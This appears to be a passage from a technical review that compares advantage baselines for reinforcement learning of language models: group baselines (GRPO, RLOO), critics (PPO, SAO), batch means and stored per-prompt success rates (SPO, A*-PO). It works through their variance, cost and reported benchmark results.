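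Zhang and colleagues object that these methods choose prompts by how the model does on the training set, although the goal is to do well on a different set of problems. A prompt with mixed rewards may teach nothing useful for that goal. Their method, L2RR, also favors training prompts whose gradients would improve results on a small sample of the target problems. Over five runs per setting, its average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.8 points above the best competing method in all six combinations of model and training set. But L2RR used a tenth of each test set to adjust its choices, while the other methods used that tenth only to decide which saved copy of the model to evaluate.

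Favoring harder prompts may be better if the aim is to solve more problems at least once. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One gives more weight to updates from prompts that remain difficult, and the other moves rollouts toward harder prompts without raising the average number per prompt. Each raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about 10% relative to GRPO. Extra weight alone can't help with a prompt whose answers all fail, because it multiplies advantages of zero.

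## Training runs that replace the group with a critic or a single sample

A group's advantages can all be zero only because its baseline is computed from its own rewards. Any baseline independent of the rollout keeps the update unbiased, so the baseline could also come from a critic, the model's past results on the prompt, or the rest of the batch. With 512 rollouts, a trainer could then sample one answer to each of 512 prompts instead of eight answers to each of 64.

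The error formula puts a limit on how much a better baseline for the prompt could reduce the gradient error. With one answer per prompt and a baseline exactly equal to p, the c₃ term disappears and the error is (c₁ + c₂)/N. With the constants that Gong and colleagues measured on GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k, this is about 13% less than with groups of eight, and 8% to 10% less than with the best group size. On base conversion, it is 38% less than with the best group size. So on typical mathematics problems, any large gain from dropping the group must come from something else, such as faster generation or a baseline that changes during an answer.

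### RLOO against PPO in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on summarization and dialogue. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
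| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic as baseline | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but so did REINFORCE with a single running average as its baseline, which uses no group. PPO seems to have done worse because of how it used its critic. PPO can replace part of the final reward with the critic's predictions, which reduces noise but adds the critic's errors. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward fell steadily as PPO relied more on these predictions.

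The size of RLOO's lead is less certain. RLOO generated two or four answers per prompt, so it also learned from more text, although going from two to four raised its average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%. The PPO run with Llama produced replies averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run failed or was badly tuned. The comparison also used short answers scored by a reward model, not reasoning over thousands of tokens.

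### One mean for the whole batch

REINFORCE++ (Hu et al., 2025) subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it needs neither a critic nor a group.

Suppose a batch contains ten answers to an easy prompt, nine of them right, and ten answers to a hard prompt, one of them right. The batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every right answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1. The advantages add up to +8 on the easy prompt and −8 on the hard one. The update therefore makes most answers to the easy prompt more likely and most answers to the hard prompt less likely. Both sums would be zero if the baseline were each prompt's own success rate.

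The batch mean pushes all answers to a prompt up or down together, but these pushes cancel out over many updates, so they add noise and almost no bias. If all gradients had similar lengths, the trainer would need about 2.8 times as many rollouts to average out the extra noise, the ratio of the total reward variance (0.25) to the variance within each prompt (0.09). The batch mean works much better when all prompts are about equally difficult.

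In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) ran a close equivalent as a control. They trained Qwen3-8B with 256 answers per update, first with a separate baseline for each prompt and then with batch normalization alone. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was much lower with batch normalization alone.

### A running success rate for each prompt

Xu and Ding's own method, SPO, remembers how the model has done on each prompt. It works as follows:

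1. Before training, the model answers every prompt eight times. The share of right answers is the first estimate, v, of the prompt's success rate.
2. For each update, the trainer draws prompts with probability proportional to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, which favors prompts that the model gets right about half the time.
3. The model answers each of these prompts once, and the answer's advantage is its reward minus v.
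4. The trainer then adds the new result to the estimate for that prompt.
5. It normalizes the advantages over the whole batch and applies PPO's clipped update.

Batch normalization does less harm here than in REINFORCE++ because the trainer has already subtracted each prompt's difficulty.

The estimate is v = α/(α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. Before adding a result, the trainer multiplies both counts by a number between 0.875 and 0.96, which is lower the more the model has changed since it last answered the prompt. If the model got two of the first eight answers right, α is 2, β is 6 and v is 0.25. If the next answer is right, its advantage is +0.75. With a multiplier of 0.875, α then becomes 0.875 × 2 + 1 = 2.75 and β becomes 0.875 × 6 = 5.25, so v rises to 0.34.

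In the main comparison, SPO and GRPO both trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Each update used 2,048 answers, drawn from 2,048 prompts with SPO and 256 with GRPO. Over five competition benchmarks, single answers were right 56.0% of the time with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO, compared with 48.1% before training. SPO had a clearer lead, 63.8% to 60.4%, when the most common of 32 answers counted as the model's answer. Xu and Ding emphasize this majority-vote result, but the methods tie on single-answer accuracy, which is closer to what both train for.

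The equal budgets also don't account for some differences between the methods. SPO's initial estimates require eight answers per prompt, so 10,000 prompts would need as many answers as 39 updates. SPO chose its prompts by difficulty, while GRPO drew them at random and did not replace zero-variance groups, which made up about 60% of its groups at first and over 80% later. GRPO therefore matched SPO's average accuracy while learning from less than half of its own answers. Choosing prompts the same way for both methods would allow a better comparison of the baselines.

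Xu and Ding also estimate that GRPO's updates are about twice as noisy as SPO's at p = 0.1 with groups of eight. Most of that factor comes from counting zero-variance groups as a separate loss. In the earlier calculation, which already includes the zero advantages from those groups, RLOO's updates are only 1.14 times as noisy as updates with a baseline equal to p.

A stored success rate has its own error, because the model changes between visits to a prompt. By the same calculation, it is as good as the baseline from a group of eight if its typical error is √(p(1 − p)/7), which is 0.19 at p = 0.5 and 0.11 at p = 0.1. SPO limits forgetting, so each update keeps at least seven-eighths of the old counts, however long ago the last visit was. If the true success rate in the example had risen from 0.25 to 0.75 since the last visit, the new estimate of 0.34 would still be far too low.

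The method therefore depends heavily on how often prompts recur. In *SPO++*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained on 128 household tasks with 6,400 attempts, an average of 50 per task. A single pass over a large training set would not repeat any prompts, so the estimates could not improve. Ruan and colleagues also note that the method needs tasks that recur in a recognizable form.

They also found a flaw in SPO's normalization. SPO makes the advantages average zero over answers, but its loss averages over tokens. If a right answer of 100 tokens gets +1 and a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets −1, the average over tokens is −0.5. Weighting the normalization by tokens raised a measure of early learning by 10.7 percentage points across three matched runs with a 0.8-billion-parameter model. They did not compare either version with GRPO.

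### Estimating each prompt's value before training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, moved all the repeated sampling to before training. Their method, A*-PO, first has the starting model answer each prompt eight times and computes

V = β · ln(average of e^(r/β)).

V estimates the best score possible on the prompt after a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. With β = ½ and two right answers out of eight, V is 0.48. This baseline is higher than the current success rate of 0.25 because it includes the improvement possible through training.

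During training, the model answers each prompt once. The trainer reduces the squared difference between r − V and β · ln(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the current model and the starting model. A right answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, and a wrong answer less likely. Brantley and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model approaches the best penalized model. The proof doesn't cover their runs exactly, because they used a much smaller β in the second stage (0.001) than in the first.

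They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 500 test problems in MATH500, as well as the time and peak memory for the largest model.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model | Hours (7B) | GPU memory (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 20.5 | 93% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 78% |
| A*-PO | 57.8 | 66.2 | 76.2 | 11.0 | 77% |

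A*-PO took less time even with its first stage included, but much of the difference from GRPO arises because GRPO generated twice as many answers and made twice as many updates during training. The experiment also included no groups larger than two, the size that gives the noisiest group baseline. The methods' accuracies are hard to tell apart except at 7 billion parameters, where A*-PO leads GRPO by 15 problems.

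The same experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of PPO and GRPO on reasoning, and it found almost no difference between them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, PPO averaged 21.5% on four competition sets after 88 hours, and GRPO averaged 21.0% after 90 hours. A*-PO reached 21.6% in 49 hours.

V never changes during training, so even when the model solves the example prompt almost every time, each right answer still gets an advantage of about +0.52. An up-to-date baseline would give it an advantage close to zero. Xu and Ding found that SPO outperformed A*-PO on AIME 2025 when the model was learning to use a Python interpreter, and they suggest that A*-PO's fixed estimates no longer fit the model as it changed.

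### Critics on reasoning and agent tasks

The strongest recent results for critics come from Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SAO, samples one answer per prompt and takes its baseline from a critic trained extensively beforehand. They update the critic twice for each policy update and freeze its attention layers to keep its training stable. SAO also drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it. Z.AI used SAO in training GLM-5.2, its open model with 750 billion parameters, for agent tasks.

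Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both used 128 answers per update, with GRPO taking eight from each of 16 prompts. The fairest comparison gives GRPO the same rule for dropping tokens:

| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

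Without that rule, GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and VAPO, an earlier method with a critic, collapsed after about 90, so stable training depended on the rule whether or not the method used a group. The equal count of 128 answers also does not include the critic's pretraining, which Hou and colleagues describe as essential.

They also tried replacing the critic with the mean of the last eight rewards on each prompt. The model trained this way scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, barely different from its 80.4% and 53.3% before reinforcement learning. This is a poor result for baselines that use past success rates, although SPO's estimates also adapt to changes in the model and start from eight answers per prompt.

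Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, repeated the comparison without the pretrained critic, which is not public. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 500 updates of 128 answers each and tested it on three years of AIME problems. Without tools, GRPO led the critic by 9.9 points after 100 updates and by 1.7 at the end (63.6% against 61.9%). With a Python interpreter, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 updates, but the critic finished 1.4 points ahead (63.2% against 61.8%).

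The early deficit came from the critic. Bai and colleagues measured its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that does no better than always predicting the average. When the policy's training began, the explained variance was about −3 on plain mathematics and −5 with tools, and it took about 30 updates to reach zero. The final differences are less conclusive because the three tests have 90 problems in all, so each gap amounts to between one and two problems.

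Bai and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their method starts with groups of eight and trains the critic on each reward minus the group mean, so the critic learns to distinguish good answers from bad ones rather than easy prompts from hard ones. After about 140 updates, it switches to one answer per prompt with the critic as baseline. It finished at 67.0% without tools and 64.6% with them, ahead of both alternatives, so in this setting the group was most useful while the critic was still unreliable.

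On SWE-bench Verified, with 256 attempts per update, the critic without pretraining beat GRPO by 0.8 points (four of 500 problems) with one 30-billion-parameter model and by 0.4 points (two problems) with another. The combined method beat GRPO by 2.6 and 1.4 points.

### Credit within an answer

A critic can also do something that no group baseline can, which is to give the tokens of one answer different advantages.

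Suppose an agent's chance of success is 0.5 at the start. A good plan raises it to 0.7, a mistaken tool call lowers it to 0.2, and the agent then recovers and succeeds. There are two simple ways to turn a perfect critic's predictions into advantages:

| Step | Group baseline near 0.5 | Change in the critic's prediction | Final reward minus the prediction before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
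| Mistaken tool call | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Recovery | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Only the change in the prediction identifies the mistake from this one attempt. This change also depends most heavily on the critic, since any error in the prediction directly affects the advantage. PPO's λ setting moves the advantage between the change in the prediction (λ = 0) and the final reward minus the prediction (λ = 1). Hou and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both bring λ closer to 1 as answers get longer. In a long answer, the last change in the prediction still has about half weight in the first token's advantage, so a late recovery still offsets an early mistake.

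Giving every token the same advantage does not bias the update. Attempts that contain the mistaken call succeed less often, so over enough attempts the call becomes less likely. The shared advantage does add noise, which grows with the number of steps that had nothing to do with the result. When an agent earns rewards along the way, GRPO also credits each action with rewards that came before it. Those earlier rewards don't depend on the action, so they add nothing to the average update, although Mishra and colleagues describe crediting them as a source of bias.

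Whether assigning credit to smaller parts of an answer improves training seems to depend on the task. Ahmadian and colleagues saw no benefit in short dialogues. Bai and colleagues attribute their mixed results to the task, arguing that a critic has more to distinguish in a series of tool calls than in one continuous solution. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a critic that makes a prediction for every token scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 after 400 updates, while versions with one prediction per turn scored 85.8% and 87.3%.

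Groups can also assign credit more finely if the trainer restarts generation partway through an answer. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model writes several endings to the same partial answer, and comparing them affects only the tokens after the shared beginning. Restarting is easy with text, but an agent's environment would have to return to exactly the same state. A trainer can arrange that with a saved copy of a code repository, but hardly with a live website.

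### Waiting for the slowest answer

GRPO and RLOO can't compute an advantage until the whole group is complete. If 5% of episodes are very slow, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one. If the trainer keeps updating the model during the wait, the finished answers grow stale.

Xu and Ding simulated this with agent episodes of very uneven length. They started 48 episodes in each case and needed 24 for an update. Collecting the first three complete groups took 486 seconds, while collecting the first 24 single episodes took 112, which is 4.35 times faster. Part of that speed comes from leaving out slow episodes, and Ruan and colleagues warn that training on the first episodes to finish can favor short ones. If the difficult tasks take longest, the model will get less training on them.

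The measured savings are smaller. Bai and colleagues ran training and answer generation at the same time on eight GPUs. On mathematics problems without tools, GRPO took 51.5 hours with the GPUs split evenly and 36.4 hours with six of them generating answers. Training with a critic and single answers took 31.8 hours with the even split, 13% less than the faster GRPO setup. With tools, the saving was 10%. The model trained with the critic also wrote shorter answers for much of the run without tools, which saves time regardless of the baseline.

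The critic takes up extra memory, which partly offsets this saving. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual estimate that a full-size critic doubles memory requirements. Brantley and colleagues measured a much smaller increase in peak memory, from 78% to 93% of the available GPU memory for the 7-billion-parameter model and almost none for the smallest one. At 7 billion parameters, though, the increase left little room for longer answers.

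Sometimes only one answer to a prompt can be scored. A user who reacts to a reply, for example, won't go back and react to seven alternatives. Hou and colleagues simulated this case with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. The critic adjusted to each change faster than a mean of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference. GRPO could not be used because each prompt had only one scored reply.

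### Equal rollouts and unequal tuning

Xu and Ding, Hou and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues all gave the methods they compared the same number of answers per update, which most of the group-size experiments did not do. Tuning is harder to equalize. Bai and colleagues used the same learning rate for every policy, but GRPO and the critic-based method had different clipping rules. GRPO used groups of eight in all three studies. Xu and Ding trained on DAPO-Math-17k, as did Bai and colleagues. For its problems, the earlier measurements suggest that groups of eight add only about 6% to the gradient error, so a better group size alone would probably not reverse the results.

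A critic has many more settings, and bad ones can ruin it. In *T1* (2026), the critic for a 27-billion-parameter agent had an explained variance of −39 when its learning rate was ten times the policy's, and +0.11 when it was twenty times. *EasyPPO* (2026) traces other failures to the handling of answers that exceed the length limit and to rewards that are much noisier on some prompts than on others. A weak result for PPO may therefore reflect a poor critic, which may also explain the very short Llama replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' work.

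*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) combines several such repairs, including limiting the critic's predictions to the possible range of rewards. The method can also give the critic the reference answer, which the policy never receives. With one answer per prompt, it matched or exceeded group-based training on models of 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. The paper acknowledges that comparing methods at equal numbers of answers leaves out the computation and memory the critic needs.

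These experiments rarely include RLOO. Brantley and colleagues left it out because earlier work had found that another method with two answers per prompt worked better, and the later comparisons use GRPO or its variants. The critics and single-sample methods of 2025 and 2026 have therefore mostly been compared with a group baseline that also uses GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation.
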